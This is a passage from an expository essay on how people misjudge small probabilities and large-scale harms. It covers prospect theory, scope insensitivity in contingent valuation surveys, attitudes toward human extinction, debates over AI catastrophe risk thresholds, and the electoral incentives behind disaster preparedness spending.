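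Zeckhauser and Sunstein avoided this problem in another test at Harvard. They asked students how much money they would demand to accept a real shock, and let them name any sum. If a student's price was below what the experimenters were prepared to pay, the deal went ahead, so students had a reason to answer honestly. For a shock straight after class, the median demand was $50 whether the shock was certain or had a 1 percent chance of happening. The groups had only 12 and 23 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but the equal medians are still hard to reconcile with the hundredfold difference that expected loss implies.

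Feelings may respond to probability even less than choices do. Sunstein cites experiments in which people waited for a painful shock. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of receiving one made no difference. In a study of risky investments, the odds affected the prices people would pay but barely affected how worried they felt. A poll asking whether people worry about something may therefore reveal little about how likely they think it is.

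### Dismissing a risk or exaggerating it

Even without gruesome descriptions, small probabilities are hard to judge. In one study that Sunstein describes, people would pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of these numbers, and taken alone they all seem small. Comparing risks side by side helps less than one might expect. In another study, people would pay only 20 percent more to reduce the risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although they should have paid about three times as much.

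These were surveys, and people may do better when they regularly spend their own money. Sunstein expected markets to correct some of the error, because a few careful buyers can affect the price for everyone else. Car prices do reflect differences in the chance of a serious accident. But no comparable market exists for protection from a global catastrophe, so careful buyers cannot make up for voters' confusion about the odds.

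An insurance experiment by Gary McClelland and colleagues suggests that people often sort small risks into two kinds, safe and unsafe. They would pay nothing or almost nothing to insure against a rare loss if they treated the risk as safe, but far more than the expected loss if they treated it as unsafe. The average can be misleading when answers split like this. Suppose ten people face a 1 percent chance of losing $40, an expected loss of 40 cents. If five bid nothing and five bid $2, the average bid of $1 suggests that people moderately exaggerated the risk, when in fact half ignored it and half greatly exaggerated it.

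The split is difficult to reconcile with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which may differ from its probability. For losses, the 1992 version of the theory gives the weight of a probability *p* as

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.69.

If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. When γ is 0.69, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. For a 1 percent chance, *p*^γ is 0.0417 and (1 − *p*)^γ is 0.993. They add up to 1.035, which becomes 1.051 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.0417 by 1.051 gives 0.040, so people treat a 1 percent chance roughly as if it were 4 percent.

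| Probability | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 13,800 | 72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 26% | 1.3 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.95 |

The formula fits the $20 penalty well. If payments are proportional to the weights, people should pay about 80 cents to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20 and about $19 to avoid a 99 percent chance. The actual medians were $1 and $18. The formula does not fit the results for shocks, however. Compared with what they would pay to avoid a shock that was sure to happen, people acted as if a 1 percent chance had a weight of 35 percent and a 99 percent chance only 50 percent. As Rottenstreich and Hsee predicted, the weighting curve was flatter for an outcome that stirs emotion.

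For rare catastrophes, the bigger problem is how the formula behaves close to zero. When *p* is tiny, the weight is approximately *p*^0.69, so the ratio of weight to probability is about *p*^(−0.31), which grows without limit as *p* shrinks. The formula therefore implies that people exaggerate a risk more the rarer it is, and that nobody ever ignores one completely. But people who refuse to pay anything for insurance give the loss a weight of zero, so a single smooth curve cannot describe both them and the people who pay too much.

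If people treat small risks as either safe or unsafe, concern about a catastrophe could change abruptly. A warning that raises the estimated probability from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 might not make most people more concerned, while a photograph or a frightening conversation might persuade many of them that they are no longer safe. Sunstein mentions research in which discussing a very small risk made people more concerned about it, even when most of the discussion was credible reassurance.

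Stating a risk over a longer period could also move it from one category to the other. In a study that Sunstein cites, 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million. Someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years takes about 40,000 trips, which brings the total risk to about 1 percent. This is the same information, but 1 percent is much harder to dismiss. Sunstein's 90 percent figure is for the single-trip risk, so it does not show how many people would change their minds after hearing the long-term risk.

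Dismissing the risk of a single trip was probably a mistake in any case. At $7 million per life, a 1 in 4 million chance of death has an expected cost of $1.75. If a seat belt prevents half of these deaths, it is worth almost 90 cents a trip, and fastening it takes a few seconds.

### Terrorism and climate change

Americans have reacted very differently to a risk of about the same size. Political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart estimate that an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack is about 1 in 4 million a year, even counting the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. In a population of 300 million, that is about 75 deaths a year. At the end of 2001, around 40 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would become a victim. *The curse of the Black Swan* (Mueller and Stewart, 2016) reports that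 the share was about the same more than a decade later.

Fear also changed what people did and what they would accept from the government. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites an econometric study that attributed a drop of as much as 30 percent in demand for air travel to fear. It also cites a 2001 poll in which almost half of Americans strongly agreed that the government must stop terrorism even if this intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003 that share had fallen to 30 percent, although personal worry had not faded.

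Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, contrasted this response with Americans' relative indifference to climate change. He argued that people roughly compare costs and benefits, and that vivid memories, outrage, probability neglect and short-sightedness influence the result. Terrorism had recent victims and identifiable enemies, while the worst damage from climate change seemed far away and reducing emissions seemed expensive. He expected Americans to support strong climate measures only if these looked cheap, or if new information, perhaps including a memorable disaster, convinced them that they would benefit fairly soon.

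The comparison is a useful illustration, but it can't isolate probability neglect because the two dangers also differ in their timing, their costs and whether someone intends the harm. Climate change is also a poor example of a small probability, since scientists expect serious damage if emissions continue. In an earlier article, *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, Sunstein (2005) called his account of such differences between countries a hypothesis that he could not establish. He was also puzzled that Europeans supported action on climate change, since they had no more memorable climate disasters to think about than Americans did. He explained their support by arguing that reducing emissions would cost the United States more, which has little to do with how people handle probabilities.

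The fear of terrorism may not have been pure probability neglect either, because many people thought the probability of an attack was high. In the polls that Mueller and Stewart cite, upwards of 75 percent of Americans thought that another attack with large loss of life was likely in the near future. They had good reason to think so in the first months, when US intelligence agencies almost unanimously expected a second and more destructive wave of attacks. The belief became harder to justify as years passed without one. Yet it persisted, whereas the effect of a disaster on flood insurance disappeared within about nine years.

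A 1993 study of flight insurance, described by Sunstein, gives clearer evidence on how people think about terrorism. People would pay more for insurance against losses due to terrorism than against losses from all causes. A policy that covers every cause already covers terrorism, so it can't be worth less. The word "terrorism" presumably brought to mind a frightening scene, which influenced people more than how much the policy covered.

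Paul Slovic and others defend the public by arguing that ordinary people have sensible concerns that death counts leave out, such as whether a risk is voluntary, controllable or fairly shared. On this view, a society may reasonably spend more to prevent murders than to prevent accidents that kill as many people. Sunstein accepted that such concerns explain some disagreements between experts and the public, but thought probability neglect explained many others. None of these concerns makes the narrower insurance policy worth more than the broader one.

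### When the bias leads to neglect

Zeckhauser and Sunstein collected cases in which they think fear led Americans to do too much. One is the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission estimated that the radiation would cause less than one case of cancer. By their account, the accident turned opinion so strongly against nuclear power that it ended construction of new plants in the United States for 30 years. Companies built coal and oil plants instead, and their pollution surely harmed more people. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a narrowly averted nuclear disaster, came out in the same month as the accident. Posner and Wiener feared that disaster films make dangers seem silly, but this film may have had the opposite effect because a real accident made its story believable.

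Their other examples include shark attacks and abandoned chemical waste. News coverage of shark attacks in the summer of 2001 led to new legislation in Florida, though there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, health officials published studies that found little evidence of harm. The studies did not reduce residents' fear, and the numbers seemed to frighten some of them more. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some drivers went to Virginia for petrol, and the extra driving almost certainly added more risk than it avoided.

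These cases show that overreaction happens but not how common it is, because Zeckhauser and Sunstein chose them as examples of it. They recognised that any one precaution may look excessive only in hindsight. They also allowed that a measure with little effect on the danger could be worthwhile if it made people much less afraid. Their most ambitious claim is that probability neglect contributed to the Iraq War. Mueller and Stewart disagree. They think supporters of the invasion already wanted it and used the 2001 attacks as an opportunity.

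Probability neglect can therefore produce too much attention as well as too little, so it does not explain the neglect of rare catastrophes by itself. Another condition must determine which occurs, and one candidate is whether people have a vivid image of the harm. They may treat a small risk as zero if nothing makes them picture the harm, and may give it much more weight than its probability justifies if something does.

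Differences in outrage may also help explain why people neglect some risks. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste with reactions to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements. When the two risks were equal, people felt more threatened by the waste and were more willing to act against it. The effect of outrage was almost as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater. Comparing the danger with familiar risks weakened the effect, but outrage still mattered about as much as a 2,000-fold difference in risk. This would help explain why people might neglect an asteroid, since nobody is to blame for one, but it is less helpful for bioterrorism or a physics accident, where someone would be to blame.

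Vivid and outrageous events do not always cause a lasting reaction. In 1985 a bomb destroyed an Air India plane that had left Canada, killing 329 people, 280 of them Canadian citizens. Canada lost about the same share of its population as the United States did in 2001. It tightened airport security and opened a police investigation, but did not go to war. Mueller and Stewart also point to Japan in 2011. They think the Fukushima nuclear accident provoked a more extreme reaction than the tsunami, although the accident appears to have killed nobody and the tsunami killed almost 20,000 people. They conclude that such reactions are very hard to predict. If so, an explanation based on images and outrage may fit past events well but help little in forecasting which dangers a society will neglect.

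### Telling a 1 percent risk from a 20 percent one

Many published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are well above the tiny probabilities in the arsenic and insurance studies. Ord put the chance of any extinction-level catastrophe in the coming century at 1 in 6, and some estimates for AI alone are similar. A person who dismisses a 1 in 1,000,000 risk as practically zero might not dismiss these. For AI, it matters more whether people respond differently to chances of 1 percent and 20 percent.

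A 20 percent chance of catastrophe carries 20 times the expected loss of a 1 percent chance, so it can justify far more expensive precautions. Under the prospect theory formula, the weight rises only about 6.5 times, from 4 percent to 26 percent, so people would notice the difference but underestimate its importance. If people respond to an AI catastrophe more as they did to the electric shock, where a 99-fold difference in probability raised payments by only 40 percent, the two estimates would have nearly the same effect. Support for precautions would then depend on whether people took the danger seriously at all, and experts would hardly affect public opinion by narrowing their estimates.

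An experiment could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers could tell separate groups that experts put the risk at 1, 5 or 20 percent, and ask how much extra tax they would pay to reduce it. Half of each group could also read a detailed story of how the catastrophe might happen. If the story made people willing to pay more but reduced the differences between the three groups, that would be evidence of probability neglect. The researchers would also have to ask whether participants believed the estimates, because someone convinced the true risk is 0.1 percent has good reason to give the same answer whichever number the experts give.

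The period over which a probability is stated can also affect how people judge it. A 20 percent chance over a century, spread evenly, is about 1 in 450 a year, and a 1 percent chance is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who hears only the annual figures might put both in the same category as being struck by lightning. People who hear the figures for the century are more likely to see that one is much larger, though they may also assume that the danger is a long way off.

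### The Challenger disaster and Pascal's mugging

A reasonable person may worry about an unlikely event when the possible loss is very large. The philosopher Price (2023) defends this principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* and applies it to AI. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harms AI was already causing.

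Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the booster rockets. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the O-rings, had warned their managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. A NASA official said he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers.

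The principle rests on the same reasoning as expected loss. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would completely prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*. It is worth taking if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If delaying a launch costs $5 million and losing the shuttle and its crew would be as bad as losing $5 billion, a delay is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 1 in 1,000. If the possible loss is a thousand times greater, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000,000.

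*Challenger* only partly illustrates this. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, reported that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. On the invented costs above, launching would be justified at the managers' figure but not at the engineers'. The threshold is the same for both, so the disagreement is about the probability. The case better supports another of Price's rules, to listen to the people who know the system best, especially when their message is unwelcome.

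For AI, Price used commercial aviation as a very rough guide to how low the threshold should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the accident rate is around 1 in 10 million flights. He suggested this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. But AI has no clear equivalent of a single flight, so the limit could apply to each new model, each year or the whole development of the technology, and these would be very different standards. The comparison also leaves out the cost of precautions, which helps to determine the threshold.

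Price's argument about the burden of proof does not need a precise threshold. Some leading AI researchers think the danger is serious, and Price says that those who dismiss it have to consider the chance that they are wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 99 percent sure that there is no danger, but accepts that if the worried researchers are right, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The sceptic should then put the overall risk at 1 percent of 10 percent, or 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the aviation figure. A sceptic could still oppose a particular precaution as too expensive or ineffective, but could not reasonably call the subject a distraction.

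*Nature*'s editors could answer that public attention is limited and that present harms deserve it more. Price acknowledged that time and money are limited but thought the same community should work on both kinds of harm, partly because decisions about today's systems will restrict what people can do later.

Price's principle is easy to mistake for probability neglect because both can lead someone to worry about an unlikely disaster. But under Price's principle, a change in probability should matter more as the stakes rise. Raising the probability of a disaster from 1 percent to 20 percent adds 19 expected deaths if 100 people are at risk, and about 1.5 billion if 8 billion are. Under probability neglect, people become less sensitive to the same change when the outcome is more frightening.

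The most serious objection to the principle is called "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to cause an enormous disaster by magic if you refuse. You think the threat is almost certainly empty, but however small a probability you give it, the stranger can threaten a disaster large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. The threshold *C*/*L* approaches zero as *L* grows, so anyone can exceed it by describing a bigger loss. The principle would then forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine how it might end in disaster. Wiener had the same difficulty with his endless list of improbable catastrophes.

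Price calls the objection reasonable but replies that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and a mugger has none. He also thinks the objection has little to do with AI, because worried researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny.

The second reply is convincing if the estimates are roughly right, but it makes the principle less important. Nobody needs a special rule about very low thresholds to take a 10 percent chance of catastrophe seriously. The rule matters most to people who think the true figure is closer to 1 in 10,000, and they may reject the researchers' numbers altogether. It also matters for dangers such as the Brookhaven collider, where the probabilities were tiny and Price's second reply doesn't help. For the collider, people have only his advice to trust the relevant experts, but the physicists' upper limits on the probability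 differed by a factor of 10 million.

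## Insensitivity to the number of victims, from birds to human extinction

Expected loss depends on the size and probability of a loss, and people can be insensitive to both. People show scope insensitivity when they value preventing a harm at nearly the same amount whatever its size. The oil company Exxon paid for the best-known example, a survey about birds.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

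In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The state of Alaska funded a survey of what Americans would pay to avoid another such spill. Economists use this method, called contingent valuation, to value things that have no market price. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, puts the total they would pay at about $3 billion, compared with an estimate of $4 million for lost recreation in the area. Most of the value came from people who might never go there but still wanted the place protected.

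Exxon hired a team of economists to test whether the method was accurate. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that the government could require the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting. Some read that about 2,000 birds died each year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Each person then wrote down the most their household would pay per year, through higher prices, to prevent those deaths.

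| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean payment by only 10 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The team had dropped 29 percent of the answers, including protests, blanks and a few enormous sums. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test and was surprised by the result.

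The psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributed the result to people valuing a typical image rather than a quantity. Someone who reads the question pictures an exhausted bird, its feathers black with oil, and offers a sum that matches the feeling. The picture is much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. On Kahneman's account, a strong feeling makes people pay less attention to quantity, just as it seemed to make them pay less attention to probability in the studies of shocks and arsenic.

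Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had earlier suggested that people in such surveys are buying moral satisfaction. If offering $25 is enough to make someone feel they have done their part for wildlife, they have no reason to offer more for a larger number of birds. Both explanations predict that people will offer about the same amount however many birds are saved, so the bird survey's results don't favor either one.

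### The economists' reply

Carson, who had led the economic part of the government's damage assessment after the spill, thought the shoppers' answers were sensible. The questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route, and all three losses look small when put that way. Carson thought many professional ecologists would have answered the same way. He reports that the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the survey in a shopping mall with losses of 1 percent and 10 percent of the birds, and found that people would pay considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

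This is a good reply if people care mainly about whether the bird population survives. It is less convincing if they care about each bird's suffering, since 200,000 birds suffer a hundred times as much as 2,000, however many other birds there are. It also does not explain the team's other experiment, which gets much less attention. Some shoppers could pay for centres that would prevent most of the damage from oil spills of less than 50,000 gallons. Others could pay for those centres plus a second set to do the same for larger spills. Desvousges reports similar results for the two groups, although the second programme included everything in the first.

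Other surveys give the economists better evidence. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, count 31 studies since 1984 in which people would pay significantly more for a larger benefit, and four in which they would not. They blame most of the failures on short, vague questionnaires. Two of the most careful surveys, one on pollution off Los Angeles and the other on an Australian conservation area, used long face-to-face interviews with pictures of what the money would buy. In both, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme.

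These results disprove the claim that people always ignore scale, but a statistically significant difference can still be too small. Economists measure its size with the scope elasticity, the percentage by which payment rises when the benefit grows by 1 percent. An elasticity of 1 means that payment rises in proportion to the benefit. If payment is proportional to *N*^*e*, where *N* is the number of birds, the elasticity is *e*. For the birds it was ln(88/80) / ln(100), or about 0.02. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, mention proposals to treat 0.2 or 0.5 as adequate. A hundredfold increase in birds would multiply payment by about 2.5 at an elasticity of 0.2 and by 10 at 0.5.

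Lopes and Kipperberg also surveyed Norwegians about oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. People would pay 1,869 kroner to prevent a very large spill and 1,086 to prevent a small one. No other pair of sizes produced a significant difference, though sensitivity to size improved once the researchers accounted for factors such as people's doubts that the plan would work. Economists still disagree about how much sensitivity is enough. Desvousges and two other economists proposed criteria for judging this in 2012, but nearly all past surveys lacked the data to apply them, according to Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with the same three economists over a related test.

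Limited household budgets make an elasticity of 1 unrealistic. At that elasticity, a family that would pay $80 a year to save 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year to save 200,000. People may also reasonably value each extra unit less. In a giant panda study that Lopes and Kipperberg cite, people would pay 72 cents per hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, and almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. It is harder to argue that a human life is worth less because many other people are also in danger.

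Carson concedes that surveys tend to fail when they ask about small probabilities, which is a serious exception for rare catastrophes. Phaedra Corso and colleagues found a remedy that worked in at least one case, when they asked people what they would pay to reduce a small risk of death. When people had only a verbal description, the size of the reduction barely affected their answers, but when the researchers added one kind of visual aid, payments rose nearly in proportion to the reduction. This suggests that people often care about the size of a risk but cannot grasp it from the numbers alone.

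### Four ways concern could grow

This table uses simple, illustrative formulas to show how much the patterns of concern on Wiener's slides differ. Concern for one death is 1, and *N* is the number of deaths.

| Pattern | Formula | 100 deaths | 10,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | *N* | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Faster than proportion | *N*^1.25 | 316 | 100,000 | 32 million |
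| Ever more slowly | *N*^0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rising, then collapsing | *N*^0.5 × e^(−*N*/10,000) | 9.9 | 37 | almost 0 |

The last two patterns are both forms of mass numbing, but they have different consequences. If concern grows ever more slowly, a million deaths still matter more to people than 10,000, but not a hundred times more. If concern collapses, people care less about the million than about the 10,000, so warning them that a disaster would be larger would reduce their support for preventing it.

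Slovic has good evidence that concern per victim falls. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The answer would have stayed at 9,000 if people had cared only about the number of lives saved, and risen to 174,000 if they had cared only about the share of victims saved. They seem to have cared about both, so each life counted for much less when the disease threatened more people. Carson's point about percentages applies here too.

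The evidence for a collapse is weaker. In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported that sympathy and donations were greatest for a single child and began to decline when there were two. But this decline is little evidence of what happens when the number of deaths rises from a thousand to a million.

The most famous experiment in this area is in *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Students received $5 for filling in a survey and were then invited to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of people going hungry in Africa gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to make people less generous to Rokia. In another experiment in the paper, teaching students that people give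 more to identifiable victims reduced gifts to Rokia but did not increase gifts to the statistical victims.

Later research has weakened the case for this result. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016), *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, found that identifying a victim had a very small effect on average, with a correlation of about 0.05. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 Americans online and found an effect close to zero. They also found signs that researchers had published successful studies more often than failed ones. The donations in their experiments were hypothetical, and giving real money might stir more feeling. Even so, the original result is now weak evidence that large numbers deaden concern. The original experiment also did not isolate the effect of numbers, because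 Rokia's story differed from the statistics in its name, details and emotional tone.

### Why many people do not find extinction uniquely bad

Wiener thinks extinction risks are "too massive to motivate empathetic public concern". The philosopher Derek Parfit had a different reason to think people underestimate how bad extinction would be. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second destroys humanity's future.

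Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, since recovery seemed more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80 percent dying and 100 percent dying from best to worst. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two.

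They asked 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The researchers recruited this group partly through a newsletter for effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can. Different participants saw different versions of the question.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing the risk |
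|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The plain answers are consistent with counting deaths correctly. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so anyone who cares only about the number of people killed should say the first difference is greater. Extinction is uniquely bad only if the people who would have lived later also count.

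Schubert and colleagues think that people concentrate on the victims and forget about the future. More people found extinction uniquely bad in the zebra and sterility versions, which were meant to weaken feelings for the victims, though the sterility effect in the United States could have been due to chance. The reminder was that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In Britain, it more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had not thought about the future at all. But the reminder had the words "the long-term consequences" in bold, so some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

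The happy future had a larger effect because it added new information. A person might reasonably think that losing a wonderful future would be terrible but losing a miserable one would not. Changing one's answer after learning which future to expect is therefore good reasoning rather than bias.

Half of the British participants who read the reminder still did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some may have answered carelessly, but others may have held the considered view that unborn people count for less, or not at all. On one such view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist do not miss anything. In another of the team's surveys, Americans were asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, near the midpoint.

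How little the future would have to count depends on how many people it might contain. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^16 future lives. If a future life has weight *w* compared with a present one, the second difference is greater when

1.6 billion + *w* × 10^16 > 6.4 billion,

which is true if *w* is more than about 1 in 2 million. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure but thinks the first difference is greater must therefore give future people almost no weight. Someone who expects only another 10 billion people to live can reach the same answer while giving each of them almost half the weight of a person alive now. People who disagree about extinction may therefore disagree about the facts more than about morality.

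More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*). Half of them answered this question directly, and their median answer was 20 percent. The other half first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million, and their median for human extinction was 9.5 percent. Comparing the two disasters seems to have made the size of the larger one easier to appreciate.

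Even 9.5 percent is very high when judged by expected deaths. Suppose the certain death of a million people would be the highest priority. A 1 in 8,000 chance of 8 billion people dying has the same expected number of deaths, and 9.5 percent is 760 times higher than that. The gap is more puzzling because, in an earlier survey by the same team, 92 percent of Americans said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly.

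Thinking about the city did not change how people wanted society to divide limited resources. Both groups gave preventing extinction about the same priority relative to issues such as healthcare and education. Giving another group a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by losses did not help either. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. They also acknowledge that they did not closely examine how much more people care about those alive today. Someone who understands the numbers could still choose healthcare because they put present suffering first.

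### Extinction warnings and present harms from AI

The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised would have a point if warnings of an AI catastrophe made people worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to a summary by DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

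The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms, which still worried them more. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes said the sample was 10,800 and listed bias, misinformation and job loss among the threats that people put first.

This is strong evidence against a simple trade-off in people's minds, at least soon after they read a few headlines. Governments and newspapers may still face a trade-off, because committees have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, makes this distinction between individuals and institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that abstract talk of future systems could distract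 people if it played down current harms, but doubts that it has generally done so. The paper argues that technology executives could also distract from current harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation.

Hoes and Gilardi's results do not show that people ignore the number of victims, because job loss and extinction also differ in how soon they might happen and how believable they are. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, has the same problem. It argues that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. People may prefer those messages because the harms could happen to them. Coleman and colleagues came closer to varying only the number of victims by comparing a city with all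 of humanity, but they asked about extinction in general and listed AI as only one possible cause.

If people are insensitive to scope, a warning of human extinction from AI will move them little more than a warning of a large accident. The death of all 8 billion people would be a toll 800,000 times that of an accident that kills 10,000. With the elasticity of 0.02 from the bird survey, concern would be roughly a third higher for extinction than for the accident, but with an elasticity of 0.2 it would be about fifteen times as high. The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether people respond to AI deaths as the shoppers in Georgia responded to birds.

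It also assumes that people find both warnings equally likely to come true. Someone who can imagine an AI system causing a fatal accident at a chemical plant, but thinks extinction is absurd, may respond more to the warning of fewer deaths because it seems more likely, even if they care a great deal about the difference between 10,000 deaths and 8 billion.

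## Disaster spending and the short terms of politicians

Officials who gain nothing by protecting voters would do little to protect them, even if voters judged the size and probability of every danger correctly. Wiener's 2010 list of the causes of neglect included short-termism, and Posner thought politicians would expect to leave office before a rare disaster struck. Researchers can check both of these arguments about incentives against election results.

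### Votes for relief and for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending in about 3,100 US counties with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They counted money spent after a disaster as relief, most of which went directly to people, such as farmers who had lost crops. They counted money spent beforehand, for example on flood control or earthquake planning, as preparedness. They compared each county with itself at other elections and adjusted for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican would not distort the results.

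Natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year in this period. The government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or about $16 on relief for every $1 on preparedness.

Voters rewarded relief spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and could easily have been due to chance.

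Yet preparedness seems to have been a very good investment. A 1 percent increase in spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. That is $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra then added the benefits in later cycles, assuming that money could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and that projects lose 6 percent of their effectiveness each year. On those assumptions, the benefits per dollar shrink by about a third each four-year cycle, from roughly $5.00 to $3.40 to $2.30 and so on, and add up to about $15.

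The 95 percent interval around the $7.37 is wide, running from about $1.60 to $13. The next dollar would also buy less than the average dollar if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects. But preparedness would pay for itself even at the bottom of that range, and the estimate leaves out any lives saved.

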